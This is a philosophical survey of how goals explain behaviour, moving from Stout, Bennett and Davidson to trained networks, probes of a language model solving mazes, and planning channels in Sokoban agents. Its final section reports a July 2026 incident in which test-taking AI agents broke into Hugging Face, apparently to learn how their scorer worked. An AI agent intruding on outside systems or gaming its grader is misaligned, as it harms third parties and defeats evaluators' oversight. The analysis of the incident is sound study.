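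Dancy allows a person's reason to be something that isn't so. According to Stout, Dancy reads "he is digging because he believes there is treasure" as "he is digging because there is treasure, as he believes", and thinks this can correctly explain the digging even when there is no treasure. Stout finds this extraordinary, because a true explanation has to cite truths. He suspects it seems acceptable only because Dancy switches from "the reason he dug" to "his reason for digging", which can mean just what the man *took* to be a reason.

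On Stout's own theory, the man believes there is treasure if his process of acting works on that assumption. Other facts, such as when the tide goes out and where he left his spade, explain what he does, and he responds to them as would be reasonable if there were treasure. The theory also covers the misread map, since it doesn't matter where the assumption came from. The explanation still includes belief, but as a description of how the process works, not as another fact that the process responds to.

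Stout's opponents draw a stronger conclusion from mistakes. As Stout presents their argument, when someone acts on a false belief, we have to explain the action by the belief. The same explanation works just as well when the belief is true. So the belief must be the more basic explanation in both cases, and the facts matter only because they affect what the person believes. In the same way, a mild winter may explain why a tree died, but only because it allowed a fungus to infest the tree.

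Stout replies that this argument tacitly assumes that if we can completely explain something without mentioning a fact, that fact is not an essential part of any basic explanation of it. He rejects this assumption because different kinds of explanation need not form a single series in which each is more basic than the last. He also compares the argument to one about perception. An illusion can seem exactly like seeing a real object, but he doesn't think it follows that we are never directly aware of real objects.

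This reply shows that the argument is not conclusive, but Stout still has to treat two similar cases differently. If an identical man were digging for treasure on an identical beach that did have treasure under it, the two men would dig in exactly the same way until one of them found something. Stout can explain the second man's digging partly by the treasure, but he can explain the first man's only by the assumption and the facts about tides and spades. He can say that the assumption helps explain both men's digging and that the treasure further explains the second man's. But then the assumption explains much of what a belief explains for Davidson, and their main disagreement is about what it is to have a belief.

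Hobbes's attempt to square the circle is a problem for Stout too, because it isn't clear what would be reasonable if the circle could be squared. Supposing that it could contradicts the rest of geometry, so we can't add that supposition and see what follows. Stout might appeal to smaller assumptions, such as that a particular curve is as long as a particular straight line. This assumption may also be false, but we can still see which next step it would make reasonable.

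### Bennett's registration

Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, summarises an account of goals from his book *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976). Like Taylor, he starts with a fact about an animal and its surroundings, namely that the animal will get G if it soon does A. On the simplest theory, G is the animal's goal if the animal does A whenever this is true.

Bennett points out that no real animal is like this. He could decide to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. That would then get it food, but the animal wouldn't do it unless it somehow had this information. He therefore revises the theory so that the animal does A when it *registers* that doing A will get it G. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) goes further, saying that no fact about an animal's environment could explain its behaviour unless the animal registered or represented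 that fact.

The feeding example concerns ignorance, but the mouse at the empty corner is mistaken. An animal can "register" something false, because Bennett explains what an animal thinks in terms of its evidence, and evidence can be misleading. Suppose an animal gives the same cry in response to dozens of different sights, sounds and smells whose only common feature is that they are evidence of a predator nearby. This entitles us to say that it cries because it thinks there is a predator. We can say the same when it cries at a stuffed leopard, since that would also be evidence of a predator.

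Some useful responses do not involve registration. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett applies the same test to a chameleon catching a fly as he does to a thermostat. If one mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement, the chameleon's wants and thoughts do not explain the catch. A creature needs more than a fly detector to register that a movement will get it a fly.

Bennett regards belief as a kind of registration that differs from other kinds only in degree, and admits he may not have described the difference correctly. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Bennett (1978) suggests what matters to him by imagining a device with fixed wiring that can answer radio messages as a pilot would but can't learn anything. He says the device would not be conscious, however many replies it had, because it lacks flexibility and the ability to learn. By this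 standard, a mouse that gives up on the empty corner after a few visits is closer to having a belief than one that keeps returning for months.

Belief differs from registration mainly in requiring the creature to be more flexible. Registration is like belief in the ways that matter for the mouse, because it can be mistaken and it combines with a goal to produce behaviour. Bennett therefore concedes much to the internalist, but he doesn't require a separate inner state that represents the goal. In his 1990 summary of the theory, an animal with the goal of getting food is in a condition in which it does whatever it thinks will get it food. The animal's thoughts about its own movements are partly about food, but nothing else in the animal has to represent food as the thing to get.

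Once we allow for mistakes, it becomes too easy to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. We could say that the mouse ran to the corner because it wanted water and wrongly thought there was some there. Bennett imagines someone explaining that an animal climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire at the top. So Scheffler's problem of multiple goals is also a problem for explanations that appeal to mental states. Bennett proposes connecting an animal's beliefs to what it has perceived, and assuming that its desires change slowly or for reasons we can observe, such as a large meal. If the mouse has only ever found cheese in that corner, it has no evidence of water there. Bennett agrees with Dennett that two accounts of an animal's mind may still sometimes fit equally well.

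The table shows how well each view explains the four kinds of failure and what each explanation requires us to accept.

| View | Absent object | Impossible goal | Useless means | Failed attempt | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite | Only if similar behaviour has succeeded | No | No | Yes, if others succeed | Too many goals fit behaviour that never succeeds |
| Wright | The cheese, but hardly the treasure | Not if the action is new and unrequired | Doubtful | Yes | Broad types of behaviour fit several goals |
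| Stout | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Yes | False assumptions that work much like beliefs |
| Bennett | Yes | Yes, if the agent can think of it | Yes | Yes | Facts explain behaviour only if the agent registers them |
| Davidson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has to explain what beliefs and desires are about |

### What makes an inner state about cheese

Davidson's account does well in the table because we have assumed that the man has a belief about treasure. Some philosophers have proposed that every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, and that this representation determines what the goal is even if the system never reaches it. Tugby objects that simple systems can hardly have such representations in a literal sense. More complicated creatures also raise a problem, because we need to know what makes a state in the cat's brain represent a mouse rather than a bird or a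 bowl of cream.

Suppose an inner state represents whatever causes it. If cheese normally causes a certain pattern of activity in the mouse's brain, but an empty cheese wrapper sometimes causes it too, then the pattern represents cheese *or* wrappers, and the mouse is not mistaken when a wrapper causes it. To allow for mistakes, we have to distinguish the causes a state ought to have from its other causes.

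A common way to do this is to appeal to functions. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, explains that philosophers have used the possibility of malfunction to account for false beliefs and misperceptions. On this approach, the state in the mouse represents cheese because its function is to guide the mouse to cheese, and it has that function because it has done so before.

Ants, for example, remove dead ants from the nest, and they recognise them by oleic acid, which decaying bodies give off. If we put some of the acid on a live ant, the others will carry it out too. The acid is what affects them, but they probably evolved to respond to it because it usually came from corpses. We can therefore say that their inner state represents a corpse and that they are wrong about the live ant. (Bennett would presumably not explain this behaviour by what the ants register, because a single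 smell produces a single response.)

The internalist can rely on the same kind of history as Wright and Millikan without arguing in a circle. He says that the mouse runs for the sake of cheese because it has a state that represents cheese, and that the state represents cheese because of how it has helped the mouse to get some. This would be circular if the earlier runs also had to be for the sake of cheese, or if we defined the state's function by the mouse's goals. But the earlier runs only have to have *led* to cheese, and the mouse may have been wandering about when it first found some.

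This explanation doesn't seem circular, because the history determines what the state represents, and the state explains why the mouse runs to the corner today, when there is no cheese. The history alone isn't enough, because a mouse with the same past that had forgotten about the cheese would not run there. But the internalist can no longer say that the mouse's present state alone makes cheese its goal. The replica that lightning created would be in the same state, but on this theory the state would not represent anything.

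Davidson and Dennett rely on interpretation rather than on functions. To interpret a person's behaviour, we have to decide what he is trying to do, so we can't identify his beliefs first and then use them to find his goals. We can work out both together, much as we solve two equations with two unknowns. This is circular only if we also use the beliefs and desires to explain what it *is* to have a goal.

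A history of success can't directly explain how someone can think about squaring a circle, because nobody has ever squared one. But Hobbes had ideas of a square, a circle and equal areas, which people had long used successfully for other purposes, and he could combine them into the idea of something impossible. This is a good reason to think that some goals depend on representations whose parts an agent can combine in new ways. The mouse can run to the empty corner without such representations, because it only needs a state that yesterday's cheese left behind.

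## Looking for goals inside artificial agents

Researchers can read every internal value in an artificial neural network, change it, and run the network again, whereas in a mouse they can record only a small part of the brain at once. They can therefore check whether two networks that behave alike work differently inside. Whether one of them could have a goal that the other lacks is a philosophical question, and the best-known argument about it is much older than these networks.

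### A table for every maze

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to an hour long. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

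The same argument applies to goals. Imagine a robot mouse with a table that lists a move for every combination of maze, cheese position and robot position. The robot would reach the cheese from any starting point and go round any barrier we added, because the table also covers the maze with that barrier. Its behaviour would be as plastic and persistent as a real mouse's, but it would only be looking up each move in the table and making it.

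The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. A maze of nine squares by nine, each either wall or open, has 2^81 possible layouts, or about 2.4 × 10^24, even before we place the cheese. Any table we could build would cover almost none of them, so the robot would be lost in nearly every new maze. Block answered that his argument needs only a possible machine, not a practical one. That seems right if we are asking what it is to have a goal, but the usual reply is still useful if we are asking about evidence. A real system that keeps finding its way through mazes it has never met can't be looking up the answers, so it must be working something out.

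It might still use a different kind of table. For one maze, a list of where each of the four moves leads from each square has only 324 lines, and a program can work out a route from it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes an algorithm called R-Max that works this way. It explores, records what each action leads to and how much reward each state brings, and then compares every sequence of actions up to a certain length. So the trouble with the robot mouse is what its table contains, which is only the results of somebody else's reasoning about how to reach the cheese.

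### Training as a history of success

Training can give a network's behaviour the kind of history that Wright's account requires. A network typically starts by acting more or less at random, and the training program adjusts its connections so that actions that earned reward become more likely. If turning towards the cheese earned reward, that is why the network now turns that way.

Butlin agrees that learning from feedback can give parts of a network functions, much as natural selection does. But he thinks many trained networks are like hearts, which have functions but no goals. His example is AlexNet, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning, which meant adjusting its connections to bring its answer for each picture closer to the right label. AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to give one answer for the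 sake of what would follow.

Butlin uses AlexNet as a counterexample to Fred Dretske's theory of action. For Dretske, behaviour is an action if the system has learned to produce it in response to an inner state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. AlexNet also meets it, because it learned to answer "panda" in response to a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas.

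In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system receives only a reward, and its actions affect what it meets next. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action, and corrects its estimates by this amount of error:

$$\text{error}=R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the current estimate for taking action *a* in state *s*, *R* is the reward just received, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimate for the best action in the next state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

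Suppose a network must turn left twice to reach cheese worth one point. Its estimates of each turn's value start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and it corrects half of each error. On the first trip, its estimate for the second turn rises to 0.5, while its estimate for the first stays at zero. On the second trip, the error for the first turn is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0, or 0.45, so that estimate rises to 0.225. The network is learning to make the first turn because it leads to the second, even though no reward has ever come straight after the first.

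Butlin proposes that a system is an agent, and has goals, only if it learned its behavior through a process that is sensitive in this way to what its actions lead to, and that works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. R-Max meets this condition by looking ahead, and DQN meets it by passing credit back. A program that finds the best route on a map supplied by its programmer does not meet it, because the program hasn't learned anything. According to *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of a richer form of agency than the minimal kind.

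On this account, two systems could behave alike although only one has a goal. Suppose we use supervised learning to train a second network to copy DQN's recorded moves. The copy might play just as well, but Butlin says it is not an agent, because its training compared each move with DQN's and did not depend on the move's consequences. Engineers could build this copy, unlike Block's machine.

Wright's formula gives a less definite answer. The copy makes its moves because DQN made them, and DQN made them because they led to points, so the points help to explain the copy's moves too. The thermostat's switching has a similar history, by way of its designers. Butlin's stricter condition marks a real difference while both networks are learning. If we changed the rules, DQN would in time play differently, and the copy would follow only if we gave it new moves to copy. But Butlin also holds that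 a network is still an agent after its developers have permanently stopped its learning. If they have stopped both networks, neither will adjust to the new rules, and treating the two alike would mislead us only about how they came to act as they do, not about what they will do.

Butlin argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their predictions during training don't affect the text that comes next. He mentions that OpenAI had trained one model, InstructGPT, further by reinforcement learning, using people's judgements of its answers. This further training should matter under his conditions for agency, because each word in an answer affects the words after it, and the training rewards the answer as a whole.

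### When two goals fit the training

Suppose we train a network in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right-hand corner. Then we put the cheese somewhere else, and the network still goes to the corner. We have to use its history to determine whether it was pursuing the cheese or the corner.

Butlin's account suggests that the goal is reward, since he says that actions are outputs selected for contributing to reward. But the reward is a number from the training program, and it may not exist after training. If we say only that the network pursues reward, we can't predict which way it will turn.

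On Wright's account, the network's goal seems to be the cheese rather than the corner. Going to the corner survived training because it led to reward, and it led to reward because the cheese was there. A second training program could reward a network for reaching the corner, whatever is in it. If both networks start with the same connections and make the same random choices, every training episode will go the same way, and they will end up identical. On this reading of Wright, one network's goal is cheese and the other's is the corner, even though they will make the same moves in every maze.

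It seems better to say that the history determines what each network was *supposed* to do. By that standard, the first network goes wrong when it ignores the cheese, but the second does not. A network's current goal depends on what its moves respond to, which in both networks is the corner. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a similar possibility, "goal misgeneralization", as a danger with advanced AI, which could carry an unintended goal into new situations. Developers can't discover such a goal from what they rewarded, so they have to test the system in new situations or look inside it.

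### Reading a model's map of the maze

Arghal and colleagues did both with the language model GPT-OSS-20B. Besides the grid where a useless key sometimes distracted the model, they built grids with two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The model picked up this key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal on 71 per cent of these trips, compared with 76 per cent in matching grids without a key. There were about a hundred trips of each kind, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

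The researchers used probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal states. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about its move and again just after. Given this activity and the coordinates of one square, the probe classified that square as wall, open space, the goal or the model's own position. The researchers applied the probe to every square to draw the map that the activity contained.

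The map was imprecise but informative. In 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network used as a probe labelled 76 per cent of the squares correctly, compared with 39 per cent for a simpler linear probe. The better probe identified the goal square 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, and the model's position 72 to 100 per cent of the time. Even in the largest grids, its best estimates of these two positions were less than two steps off on average. However, it tended to give neighbouring squares the same labels, and it was worse at finding walls. After the model had reasoned, the share of squares that the probe labelled correctly fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

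Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with these maps. On average, 82.5 per cent of the moves were among the best available on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. They conclude that many errors come from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but two of the four moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map. The researchers suggest this is because they had reduced a blurred estimate of position to a single position. When they allowed several possible positions, the moves fitted the maps better than the real grid, but any move is more likely to fit when more positions are allowed.

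They also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity all at once, so that a probe could not use its guess about one move to help with the next. The best probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For longer stretches, the activity from before the reasoning was more useful, and the probe used it to get the first five moves all correct 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Guessing is a low standard, though, because a path through a grid often continues in the same direction. A larger probe did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the probes weren't solving the mazes themselves.

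Arghal and colleagues take these results to show that reasoning reorganises what the model represents, shifting the focus from the layout of the grid and the longer route to the next move. But a probe can show only that information is present, and the model might not use it. The information labelled "goal" also may not represent the model's own goal. The model reads a text version of the grid that includes a symbol for the goal, and it might record where that symbol is even if we told it to go somewhere else. We could test this by giving it another destination and checking whether the probe still points to the symbol.

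To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's move changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the symbols that describe the grid or just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed from those symbols is close to giving it a different grid, so a different move is to be expected. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between these representations and the model's behaviour.

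### Plans in a box-pushing network

The causal evidence is much stronger for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for planning.

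The researchers guessed that the network would track two things about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Linear probes could read both from the network's activity for that square alone. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had probably predicted its own moves. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and found a longer one. By altering these representations, the researchers could get the network to form and carry out a different plan.

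Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the plans without probes in a similar network. Its internal state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, laid over the board. Many channels stand for a direction, and a high value at a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in that direction. To test whether the network relied on these channels, they stopped 59 of them from carrying information from one step to the next. The proportion of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Stopping the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. Stopping 37 of the 59, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the the difference was not explained by the number of channels stopped.

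They also edited the channels to make the network choose a different move.

| What the researchers edited | How often the network made the new move |
|---|---|
| Channels for the very next move | About 99% |
| Channels for the paths of both boxes and player | 88.1% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes only | 86.3% |
| Channels for the path of the player only | 53.2% |
| Box directions found with a probe | 82.5% |
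| Player directions found with a probe | 20.7% |

The figure for the player's path is low because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. The last row gives reason to be cautious about probes, since editing what a probe had found in the network's activity often did not change the move.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also see how a plan develops. Some connections start a path next to a box or a target, and others extend it one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps so that another route can take over. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle by making the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. That success would be hard to explain if these connections just happened to be active while something else chose the moves.

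These networks therefore contain internal goal-representations, states that stand for a particular box reaching a particular target and that steer the pushes. They also work out in advance what to do, at least within their game, which Stout said the neural networks of his day did not. The experiments don't show that the networks represent how much the outcome is worth. Nobody ran the equivalent of a devaluation test to see whether a network would leave the boxes alone if the targets lost their value.

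### Looking in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can find goals by searching a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, which were to separate different pairs of clusters of points. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights, meaning the strengths of its connections. With enough networks to judge by, neither kind of classifier did better than chance.

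They admit that the classifier may be to blame, but they think the deeper reason is that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that you usually can't tell from a network's weights which of two goals it has. They conclude that goals are "not directly encoded".

Yet the weights must determine which task a network has learned, because we could find out by running the network on points from both tasks. The task is still hard to identify from a list of the weights. If a network has hidden units between its input and output, swapping two of them, together with their connections, reorders many of the weights but leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same. Ten hidden units can be arranged in more than three million ways, and the classifier would have had to learn that all of them are equivalent. It is also doubtful that separating clusters of points is a goal at all, since on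 Butlin's account it would be a function, like sorting pictures.

Researchers have had more success with activity than with weights. Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model Llama 2 on maths problems, some to predict only one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each text and others to predict every token. A classifier given the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds, even after training on a different set of problems, and it placed copies trained on ten tokens in between. Xu and Rivera chose this contrast because they expect an agent whose rewards are rare to look further ahead. But predicting one token is no more far-sighted than predicting all of them, so the classifier may detect how the models were trained without detecting goal-directedness, and it doesn't reveal which goal a model has.

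The Sokoban research also suggests that different networks may represent their goals in similar ways. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels in four other networks they had trained independently. They identified these channels by how well their activity predicted later moves, since they did not expect a given channel to do the same job in each network. A search for goals probably has to work the same way, by looking for states with a certain role rather than a particular set of numbers.

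### Goals that are partly outside the agent

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal need not be completely inside an agent, because the environment partly defines it. They give three examples. A mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A therapist tells a client that she is really looking for recognition. An astronaut thinks she is going to the Evening Star, but an astronomer could tell her that she is going to Venus.

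The astronaut has an inner representation of her destination. The environment determines which object it stands for, so we couldn't discover that it stands for Venus by examining her brain alone. This counts against the idea that inner states determine everything about a goal, but not against the idea that she needs an inner representation. The client may also have an inner desire for recognition without being aware of it.

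The mouse is more like the network that went to the corner. If we offer it yellow plastic, it will presumably run to that. We can say that it is after cheese and relies on yellow as a sign of it, as platelets rely on a sequence of amino acids. We can also say that it is after yellow things. Its history and surroundings give us a reason to prefer the first description, but the second better predicts what it will do in a room full of plastic.

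The argument may be more convincing for language models. GPT-OSS-20B headed for the goal square because it was instructed to, and those instructions stayed in the text it read at every step. If someone had changed them halfway through a trip, the model would probably have gone somewhere else. So part of what gave it that goal was written down outside the network, like the treasure hunter's map, although the network still had to read the instructions and act on them.

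### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

People sometimes have to infer an artificial agent's goal without using probes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test in which each had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked.

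The best evidence for this is what the agents already had. Well before the attack, they had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any of their tasks. Many were also confident that nobody could exploit the flaw in their own task, in which case there was no genuine solution to steal. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag that they had obtained in the wrong way. Information about the scorer would therefore be valuable to them even though they had the flags. (They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI was not running any such check, and they could simply have handed the flags in.)

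METR also used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. At least 86 must have had both motives, much like Davidson's poisoner, so we can't tell from a list of motives which one they acted on. METR had the AI pick each agent's primary motive, and the AI chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of them and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might want a record of an earlier attempt because it contained a solution, or for some other reason.

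An agent might also misstate its motive in its written reasoning, as Adrian did in his sincere account of his gift. A more informative test would be to tell some agents that nobody will check how they obtained their flags and see whether they still try to break in. Agents that were trying to satisfy the scorer should stop, while those that wanted a genuine solution for its own sake should keep trying. METR could not have tried this with the main model involved because it had no way to run that model.
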